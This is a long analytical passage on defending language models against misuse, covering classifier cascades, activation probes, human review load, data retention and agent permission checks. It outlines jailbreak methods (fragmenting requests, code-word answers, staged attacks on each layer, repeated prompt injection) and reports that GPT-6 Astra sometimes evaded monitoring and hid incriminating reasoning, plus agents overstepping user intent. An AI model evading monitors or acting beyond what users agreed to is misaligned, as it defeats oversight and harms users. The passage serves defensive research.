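*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. Some attacks scatter pieces of a request through a longer text, so the input classifier doesn't recognise the request. Others get the model to answer in code words, which the output classifier can't interpret without seeing the question.

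Such disguises also have a drawback for the attacker, because the model performs worse under them. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one attack of this sort and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better-designed one could preserve more of the model's ability.

The Anthropic team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches, each in the context of the prompt. This used 50% more computation than their version of the older system because a larger model now read the outputs.

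A two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Its first stage used about a third as much computation as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of computation, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The newer second-stage classifier alone would have reduced computation threefold, so the cascade contributed a further factor of about 1.8.

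OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for a subject, such as biology, instead of signs of a jailbreak. Checking the topic is easier because it doesn't require judging intent, but it also sends harmless requests, such as biology homework, to the second stage.

### A probe as the first stage

Most of the remaining computation came from the first stage, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. The probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

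Training a probe for streaming raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is dangerous. The team therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and gave the tokens unequal weights:

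L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, σ turns it into a probability, y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE is a standard penalty for wrong predictions. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose the score is −3 in the harmless opening and +2 once the text turns harmful. The later token counts about 150 times as much as the earlier one, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident alarm, which is useful because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

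The averaging prevents a single odd token from triggering an alarm. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, so it stores only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks they had not used in training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The probe did worse when it read fewer of the model's layers.

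Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier worked best. Their scores differed more from each other than the scores of the two separate classifiers did, which suggests that the probe detects different signs of harm. The team chose the mixing weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

In the final system, the probe follows every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. When its score passes a threshold, the second-stage classifier reads the exchange too, and the verdict depends on both:

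z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

### What the successor saves

The team compared four systems. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
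| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. If the exchange classifier adds roughly 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the final system adds about 0.6%. This is only an estimate, because the exchange classifier and the 2025 version were not identical.

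Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the final system. The 0.05% rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, during a shadow deployment, in which a system scores requests without acting on them. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them, and some of those refusals would be correct. The classifiers cover only weapons of mass destruction, and a guard against every kind of harm would probably refuse more.

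The final system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, at about 0.005 per thousand queries. That rate reflects a single discovery, and one more would have made it higher than the rates for both the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and for the last two systems the team replaced four of the eight questions and changed how it paid for successful attacks.

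No participant found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Four such jailbreaks had worked against the older design, after 27 hours on average. Participants in the paid programme had not found one against the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

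## How much human review can a defence rely on?

A cascade can also end with a person who decides the cases that the automatic checks leave open. Hong and colleagues list human involvement as a single item in the defender's budget, but it covers three jobs with different delays and limits. The delays in this table are approximate.

| Job | When it happens | Delay | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
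| Approving an action | Before the software runs the model's tool call | Seconds to minutes, during which work stops | The attention of one user |
| Examining a flagged exchange | After the answer or action | Hours to days | The number of reviewers, and what they are allowed to read |
| Labelling a new attack | After someone notices it | Hours, before an update can start | The number of people who can recognise the attack |

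Only human approval can prevent the harm in the current case. Examining a flag may lead the operator to suspend an account, and labelling helps the defence stop later attempts.

### Approving actions one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Under its original settings, it asks the user for permission first. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), puts the figure at 97%.

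The share of dangerous commands that people stop is a more useful measure of human review than their approval rate. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. To measure the share that people stop, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

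In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers had refused six of the 116 it allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

This was a company's study of its own product, and the testers' own code was not at risk. A developer in charge of a live database would presumably read more carefully. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers remained, since those who reached 50 requests could have been the ones who clicked fastest.

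Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Many users turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A defence that relies on human approval therefore depends on users leaving these requests on.

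People seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of them probably just disliked the plan, so the figure is better evidence that users pay attention than that they can spot danger.

Human review may be most useful when it's unclear whether the user agreed to an action. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared work. The user knows best what they meant,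 so asking them at that point could settle what the classifier can only guess.

Auto mode prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the session instead. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### How many flags reach the reviewers?

Examining exchanges afterwards doesn't hold up the user, but the work grows with traffic. Let N be the number of exchanges per day, p the share that are harmful, t the detection rate (the share of harmful exchanges flagged) and f the false positive rate. Then

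Flags = N · (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Share of flags that are truly harmful = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

In both formulas, p·t represents the harmful exchanges that the guard catches and (1 − p)·f the harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags one harmless exchange in 1,000. That produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false alarms, so only 0.9% of the flags are correct. A reviewer who examines 200 flags in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The service would need 51 reviewers at work every day, or about 71 on staff if each works five days a week.

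If the operator can afford only 1,000 reviews a day, f has to fall to about 0.00009, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless exchanges. The table shows how the load changes with t and f:

| Detection rate t | False positive rate f | Flags per day | Share truly harmful | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 10,090 | 0.9% | 51 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 10,100 | 1.0% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | 5,090 | 1.8% | 26 |
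| 0.9 | 0.00009 | 990 | 9.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.000009 | 180 | 50% | 1 |

Perfect detection adds only ten flags and hardly changes the share that are real, because false alarms far outnumber real flags. The third row has about the same flag rate as Anthropic's probe-and-classifier system, so reviewing all of that system's refusals would take about 25 people at this volume of traffic.

### The base-rate fallacy

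This argument comes from research on intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

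Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so p is 0.00002. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the rate is one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false positive rates between ten and 1,000 times higher than his target of one in 100,000.

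Axelsson was less concerned about the number of alarms than about their effect on the one security officer who had to deal with them. If most alarms are false, the officer learns to ignore them all, even when there is time to investigate each one. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He also cited advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are more used to false alarms.

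By that standard, a budget of 1,000 reviews solves only part of the problem, because five people could read all the flags but about nine in ten would still be false alarms. Full-time reviewers may tolerate this better than an officer with other duties, since they expect to close most cases without action.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more when few of the flagged cases are real. Suppose reviewers correctly confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms. With f = 0.001, they confirm 81 real cases and 200 false ones, so 71% of the confirmed cases are harmless. With f = 0.00009, they confirm only about 18 false ones, and the harmless share falls to 18%. An operator who suspends accounts after human review can therefore still punish mostly innocent people if the guard raises too many false alarms.

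### Ranking, sampling and grouping

An operator with too many flags can rank them by the guard's score and have people read the top 1,000. This works like a stricter threshold, except that the number of reviews stays fixed when traffic rises. The value of ranking depends on how well the score separates real cases from false alarms. If 60 of the 90 real cases rank in the top 1,000, reviewers can find those 60, but the other 30 go unread. For a rare but catastrophic harm, ranking by possible damage may be better, even if reviewers then read more false alarms.

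Reviewers who read a random sample of 1,000 flags would find only about nine real cases. Sampling is a poor way to catch attackers, but it does estimate how many flags are real. Nine cases in the sample, give or take three, imply about 90 among all the flags, give or take 30.

Sampling is much less useful for estimating how many attacks the guard misses. In the example, ten of the almost ten million exchanges it doesn't flag each day are harmful. A team that read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges every day would find one about every three years. The operator therefore has to estimate t mainly from tests with known attacks, which may not resemble the attacks it faces.

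Grouping flags by account can reduce the load much more. Suppose the harmless traffic comes from one million accounts with ten exchanges each, and the 100 harmful exchanges come from five accounts with 20 each. The operator reviews an account only if the guard flags at least two of its exchanges in a day. If false alarms occur independently, about 45 innocent accounts will get two or more flags by chance. All five abusive accounts will almost certainly get at least two as well. Reviewers then examine about 50 accounts, 10% of which are abusive.

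But false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a toxicology student or a crime novelist may set off the guard repeatedly. Suppose the same 10,000 daily false alarms all come from 10,000 such accounts, each with a 10% chance of a flag on each exchange. About 2,640 innocent accounts would then reach two flags, and only 0.2% of the accounts under review would be abusive. An attacker who opens a new account for each request would also stay below the limit.

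*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the base-rate argument to users. Hackers are such a small share of all users that someone flagged by even a good detector may still be less likely to be a hacker than not. The paper treats acting on every signal as too costly and ignoring signals as useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies, which hold off acting until there is more evidence. With a language model, waiting gives an attacker more time, so, like fast updates, it suits only harms that are individually small.

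### Who may read a flagged conversation?

Comparing exchanges over several days requires storing them. Many business customers had zero data retention arrangements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, and began keeping the data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works.

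Under this policy, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flagged one, a "small set of approved reviewers" could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Even so, many regulated businesses found the requirement hard to accept. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models.

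OpenAI took a different approach in August 2026, while Anthropic still required data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system then in testing with early customers. Automated checks look for patterns across related exchanges, which stay on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. If the checks find a risk, OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal a decision. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

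OpenAI may therefore have to decide, without reading the conversation, whether to act against a customer. In the example with ten million exchanges, fewer than 1% of flags were correct, so a decision based only on the category and severity would often be wrong unless the automated checks were far more precise. The customer could appeal to correct a mistake, but might have to reveal the content that zero retention was meant to protect.

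In September 2026, Anthropic announced a similar system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that businesses can store the data in their own cloud accounts and receive flags directly from Anthropic's automated monitoring. Anthropic says that human review still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but many customers wanted their own employees to do it. Some handle legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports that few people are allowed to see. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue.

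Dividing the queue among customers gives each of them fewer flags to review but doesn't make the flags more accurate. At the rates in the example, a bank with 50,000 exchanges a day would get about 50 flags, which one person could read in two hours. Only about one real case would turn up every two days, so the bank's reviewers would get little practice in recognising misuse. They would also struggle to notice an attack spread across several companies. If the misuse came from within the bank, the attacker's colleagues would be the first to hear of it.

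Neither company's announcement gives the number of flags its monitoring produces, the number of people who review them or the share that turn out to be real. Anthropic's retention policy doesn't give the number of approved reviewers either. So an outsider can't tell from these documents whether either company, or its customers, has enough reviewers.

### Labelling attacks for the next update

Labelling work grows with the number of new techniques, and much less with traffic. Sangfor's 15 threats in two months, at about two hours of staff time each, add up to about 30 hours, which a small team can easily handle.

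Privacy rules also affect labelling, however, because labellers need to read examples. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lets the company use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content. This applies even if the user has opted out of model training. An earlier version specifically mentioned training models for Anthropic's Trust and Safety team. If a new jailbreak appears only in logs that a business customer controls, the developer may have no example to label unless that customer shares one.

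Labels used to train the guard also have to be more accurate than decisions to look into an account, because any errors go into its training data. In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed 281 cases, of which 200 were harmless. A guard trained on all 281 would learn to block many ordinary requests. If a second person with the same error rates checked those cases independently, about 73 real cases and four harmless ones would remain. The extra check would take less than a day and a half of one person's time. More than four harmless cases would probably get through, though, because the same request, such as a historian's question about nerve gas, could mislead both reviewers.

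## How do the choices limit one another in a whole system?

Most deployed systems combine several defences, and choosing one often weakens or rules out another. For example, a service that stores no conversations has few real attacks it can use to update its guard. The table gives example defender models for three typical deployments, with the language model's developer as the defender.

| Field | Hosted chat service | Model with downloadable weights | Agent that uses tools |
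|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Block detailed help with weapons, with few refusals of ordinary questions | Keep the model a poor source of weapons help, even after further training | Block actions the user did not ask for, such as sending out private files |
| Deployment layer | Input, model and output | Model only, through filtered training data and refusal training | Model, text that tools return, and every tool call before it runs |
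| Knowledge | Known jailbreak families and some unknown ones | Unknown attacks by people with white-box access | Known injection families, with strict permissions to limit the damage from unknown ones |
| Adaptivity | Self-red-teaming before release, dynamic guards afterwards | Self-red-teaming before release, static afterwards | Self-red-teaming before release, dynamic guards afterwards |
| Budget | Half a second of delay, 1% more computation, 1,000 human reviews a day | Heavy computation in training, nothing per request, no review | 0.3 seconds per action, user approval for a few irreversible actions |

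In the middle column, publishing the weights determines most of the other fields. The developer can't count on outside checks, updates or human review, so it has to spend the whole budget before release on a defence that can withstand further training.

Another defender would have a different profile. A hospital that downloads the same model to answer patients' questions can add guards, keep logs and review anything flagged, because patients reach the model only through the hospital's software.

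The developer of a hosted model can add a classifier after release to block a jailbreak, but can't add one to copies of a model already on other people's computers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Claude Fable 5 gained a classifier that blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure is for a known attack and doesn't show how well the classifier blocks new ones.

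### What fifty checks do to an agent

The agent's defence has to check each action before the software carries it out, so delays and false alarms build up over a task. For n actions, with a check that takes t seconds and has a false positive rate of f per action:

Extra time = n · t

Share of harmless tasks stopped = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The second formula assumes that errors are independent and that any false alarm ends the task. With t = 0.3 seconds, the results are:

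| Actions in the task | Extra time | Tasks stopped, f = 0.5% | Tasks stopped, f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 s | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 15 s | 22% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 60 s | 63% | 9.5% |

A guard that checks every action and wrongly flags 0.5% of them stops more than a fifth of 50-action tasks, though that rate might be acceptable in a chat. To stop only 1% of these tasks, it could raise at most one false alarm in about 5,000 actions. These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors probably cluster, because a security engineer's work may set off the guard repeatedly while an accountant's never does. Clustering lowers the share of tasks stopped, but the people whose work sets off the guard then lose most of it.

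The operator could have the agent ask the user about a flagged action instead of ending the task. At f = 0.5%, the user would get about one question every four tasks, compared with 50 per task if they had to approve every action. This works only if the user reads the question, and people often don't.

A cascade would save time. If a 0.02-second check covers every action and sends a tenth of them to the 0.3-second check, a 50-action task takes 2.5 seconds longer, compared with 15 seconds if the slower check covered every action. Checking only actions that change something would also save time, but it is hard to know which actions are safe to skip. Even opening a web page can be unsafe. Barcha Correia and colleagues list a known kind of leak in which the address the model opens contains the user's data.

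### When layers miss the same attacks

Engineers call the use of several protective layers defence in depth. Its value depends on whether the layers miss different attacks:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose layers A and B each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, B also misses 10% of the attacks that A misses, so only 1% get past both. If the layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and B adds nothing. If B misses 40% of what A misses, 4% get through.

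The results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough check of whether two layers, Llama-3's own refusals and a guard on prompts, fail independently. Without a guard, 23.7% of attacks succeeded. Llama Guard let 70.4% of the prompts pass, so independent failures would give a success rate of 0.237 × 0.704, or 16.7%, but the measured rate was 22.7%. GuardReasoner let 28% of the prompts pass, so independent failures would give 6.6%, but the measured rate was 13.5%, about twice as high.

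The guards often missed the attacks that Llama-3 failed to refuse. For example, GuardReasoner let most multi-turn prompts pass, and X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, was also very effective against Llama-3. Part of this overlap may come from attacks that adapt to the system and keep searching until they find a prompt that both layers miss. Layers that fail independently on a fixed test set may therefore fail together against a determined attacker.

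False alarms also add up across layers. If two layers each block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% when they flag the same requests and almost 2% when they flag mostly different ones. An operator who can accept only 1% in total may have to loosen both thresholds, and each layer then misses more attacks. Adding a weak layer can therefore reduce protection if the limit on false alarms stays the same.

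Layers are more likely to miss different attacks if they rely on different information. This is partly why Anthropic's pairing of a text classifier with a probe on the model's activations worked well. Two text classifiers trained on the same synthetic examples probably miss many of the same attacks. A permission limit works differently from a probe or a classifier, because an agent without access to the mail program can't send an email, however convincing the injection is.

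### An open pipeline

Companies rarely let outsiders take their layered defences apart, so researchers at FAR.AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute built an open one. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, put a classifier on each side of Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025. The system shows the model's answer m(q) to a query q only when

f_q(q) < t_q **and** f_r(m(q)) < t_r

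where f_q and f_r are the harm scores for the query and the response, and t_q and t_r are the thresholds. Otherwise the user gets an empty reply.

They compared several guard models in this arrangement, all smaller than the protected model to keep costs reasonable. The best was Gemma 2, a general model with 9 billion parameters, which they gave instructions and a few examples but no extra training. It did better than ShieldGemma, a guard that Google fine-tuned from the same base model. With Gemma 2 checking both inputs and outputs, none of three ordinary attack methods succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of requests that have no innocent use.

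The team set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. Even so, a staged attack that targeted each layer in turn succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. Testing with ordinary attacks had therefore greatly overstated how well the pipeline protects against an attacker who targets its parts.

McKenzie and colleagues kept the user's query from the output classifier so that a prompt written to fool the input classifier couldn't also fool the output one. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both the query and the output. Hiding the query makes the two classifiers less likely to fail together, but it gives the output classifier less information. A system could run both kinds of output check, but it would need more computation and raise more false alarms.

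### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a defence meant to stop people from misusing the model and to stop the model from taking harmful actions on its own. The survey's attacker model covers only misuse by people.

OpenAI defends the model at several layers. It trained the model to be more robust to jailbreaks, including in long tasks, and retested it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. New rounds of automated red-teaming searched for other jailbreaks. To counter cyber abuse, OpenAI also looks for misuse offline and uses safety classifiers around the model, some of which read its activations.

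The layers also exchange information. When OpenAI flags a user as potentially high-risk, the model can apply a stricter refusal boundary to that user, as it learned to do in training. A false positive from the account check could then make the model less useful by causing needless refusals in later conversations.

OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by outside customers of Astra, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The system is similar to the one for OpenAI's internal work, which the company described in August as a cascade. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to increasingly expensive automated investigators. For internal work, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity. If customer monitoring is as fast, it could interrupt an intrusion that lasts for hours, but it would be too late to stop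 a single bank transfer. The model's training and any checks before the action have to prevent such a transfer.

Changing the model can also weaken an unchanged monitor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment. That is plausible, because OpenAI saw the evasion largely in tests that called for it. But if the monitor relies partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour became harder to detect.

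### Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

With Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic accepted more false alarms in return for better protection. The model's *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September, says the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" because of the model's capabilities. Meanwhile, Anthropic is trying to reduce its classifiers' false positive rate.

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it adds in production. The model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. The safeguards outside the model therefore have more malicious requests to block. A customer's protection depends on both the model's refusals and those safeguards, so the refusal rates alone don't measure how safe the finished product is.

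The same model can have different defences in different products. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it has standing safety instructions, than through the API without them.

On 9 November, Anthropic released a newer system in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme. Anthropic therefore doesn't need one threshold that suits both an anonymous user and a hospital's security team.

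When Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers it, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in June that the safeguards on the original Fable 5 triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. If the rate was anywhere near that limit, customers would have found outright refusals much harder to accept. The older model still needs adequate defences of its own, because it receives the requests that looked most dangerous.

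In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two areas, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The figures include both correct and mistaken blocks, so they don't give a false positive rate.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared the two on its biological-weapons classifiers and judged the result itself.

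### Defences that backfire

The 2026 revision of the survey by Hong and colleagues no longer lists the five defender fields in its section on threat models. It introduces such dimensions where they become relevant, and records each experiment as a configuration:

⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩

The letters stand for the model, attack, defence, data sample and judge. Two results are directly comparable only if all five match, along with settings such as thresholds and query limits. The team tested 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence on the same 100 harmful requests. The table shows five defences on five open models. "Backfire" is the share of prompts that got a safe answer without the defence and a harmful one with it. The accuracy column is for IFEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

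| Defence | Attack success without and with it | Backfire | Change in accuracy | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter (list of forbidden phrases) | 37.9% → 2.5% | 0.6% | −32.5 points | 9.1 s |
| PrimeGuard (routes requests by risk) | 37.9% → 6.9% | 2.4% | −9.9 points | 23.7 s |
| SmoothLLM | 37.9% → 30.5% | 9.1% | −13.9 points | 104.4 s |
| GradSafe | 38.3% → 36.8% | 9.5% | −0.3 points | 12.1 s |
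| RPO (optimised safety prompt) | 37.9% → 41.2% | 17.7% | −7.2 points | 12.8 s |

The output filter gave the best protection but made the models much less useful. On six hosted models, including GPT-5.2, it lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points, from 89.2%. The survey's original budget field doesn't cover this kind of loss, so a defender model could list the filter as having a low budget. The budget should also include limits on lost accuracy and needless refusals.

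A filter that only removes text can't turn a safe answer into a harmful one, so its backfire rate of 0.6% probably comes from answers, attacks or verdicts that vary between runs. RPO backfired far more often, changing the answers to 17.7% of prompts from safe to harmful and about 14.5% from harmful to safe. The attack success rate therefore rose by only about three points, despite large changes in both directions. RPO also backfired on 19.5% of plainly worded harmful requests with no attack.

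The measured effect of RPO depends on the judge. RPO raised attack success by 3.2 points when GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers alone. It lowered attack success by 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero, under the HarmBench classifier, which also receives a description of the harmful request. It lowered attack success by 2.0 points under a check for standard refusal phrases, but that check measures only wording, so it would count a harmful answer that opens with an apology as safe.

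What the judge reads can matter even more. Hong and colleagues gave HarmBench the same saved answers twice. It labelled 3% to 18% of them harmful when shown the original harmful request and 83% to 94% when shown the disguised prompt, depending on which model had written the attacks. The team has not yet compared its judges with human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which labels are right.

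A low attack success rate may not reflect safety. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plainly worded requests but only 24.8% after attacks had disguised them. In many cases it failed to understand the disguised version. A test on such a model might wrongly count these failed attacks as successes for the defence.

The configuration must also include the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, was operating a graphical interface, one prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed every time.

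Newer models do better on such tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts in a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan. The browser result doesn't rule out occasional failures, since a true attack success rate of 2% would produce no successes in 129 independent trials about 7% of the time.

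A configuration records how someone measured a defence. It leaves out whether the defence was built for that kind of attack and how much delay the operator could accept, both of which a defender model includes. The two descriptions also help readers catch misleading names. For example, the "perplexity filter" in the software that accompanies the survey scores the model's answers, whereas the original method scores prompts. The software's version therefore belongs to a different deployment layer and may fail on different attacks.

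### What other classifications include

Wang and colleagues classify guardrails along six dimensions, which only partly match the five fields:

| Dimension | Nearest field | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention stage | Deployment layer | A separate category for checks while the model runs, such as probes |
| Technical paradigm | None | Whether fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model makes the decision |
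| Safety granularity | None | Whether the guard examines tokens, whole messages or whole conversations |
| Reactiveness | Adaptivity, though with a different meaning | Whether the guard alters the input |
| Applicability | Deployment layer, in part | Whether the guard needs white-box access |
| Explainability | None | Whether the guard gives reasons for its verdict |

Granularity is the most useful addition. Two input guards can have identical entries in all five fields even if one reads only the latest message and the other reads the whole conversation. Only the second might catch an attack whose messages look harmless one by one. But the six dimensions don't record which attacks a guard was built for or whether it learns after release, and Wang and colleagues treat cost as a separate measurement.

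Explanations help a reviewer decide whether a flag is correct, but Wang and colleagues warn that explanations may create new openings for attack. A defender model could therefore record what a refusal reveals to the user. In McKenzie and colleagues' main threat model, the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request. Giving the same reply at every layer would reveal less to an attacker but make it harder for an honest user to see what went wrong.

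Barcha Correia and colleagues reviewed 88 studies and sorted defences mainly by the stage at which they act, such as training, evaluation or deployment. Their scheme includes restrictions on use and watermarks that link a text to the model that wrote it. Neither has an obvious place in the five fields, nor does Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos only to verified organisations. Restricting access in this way changes who can attack the system, so it affects how strict the other layers need to be.

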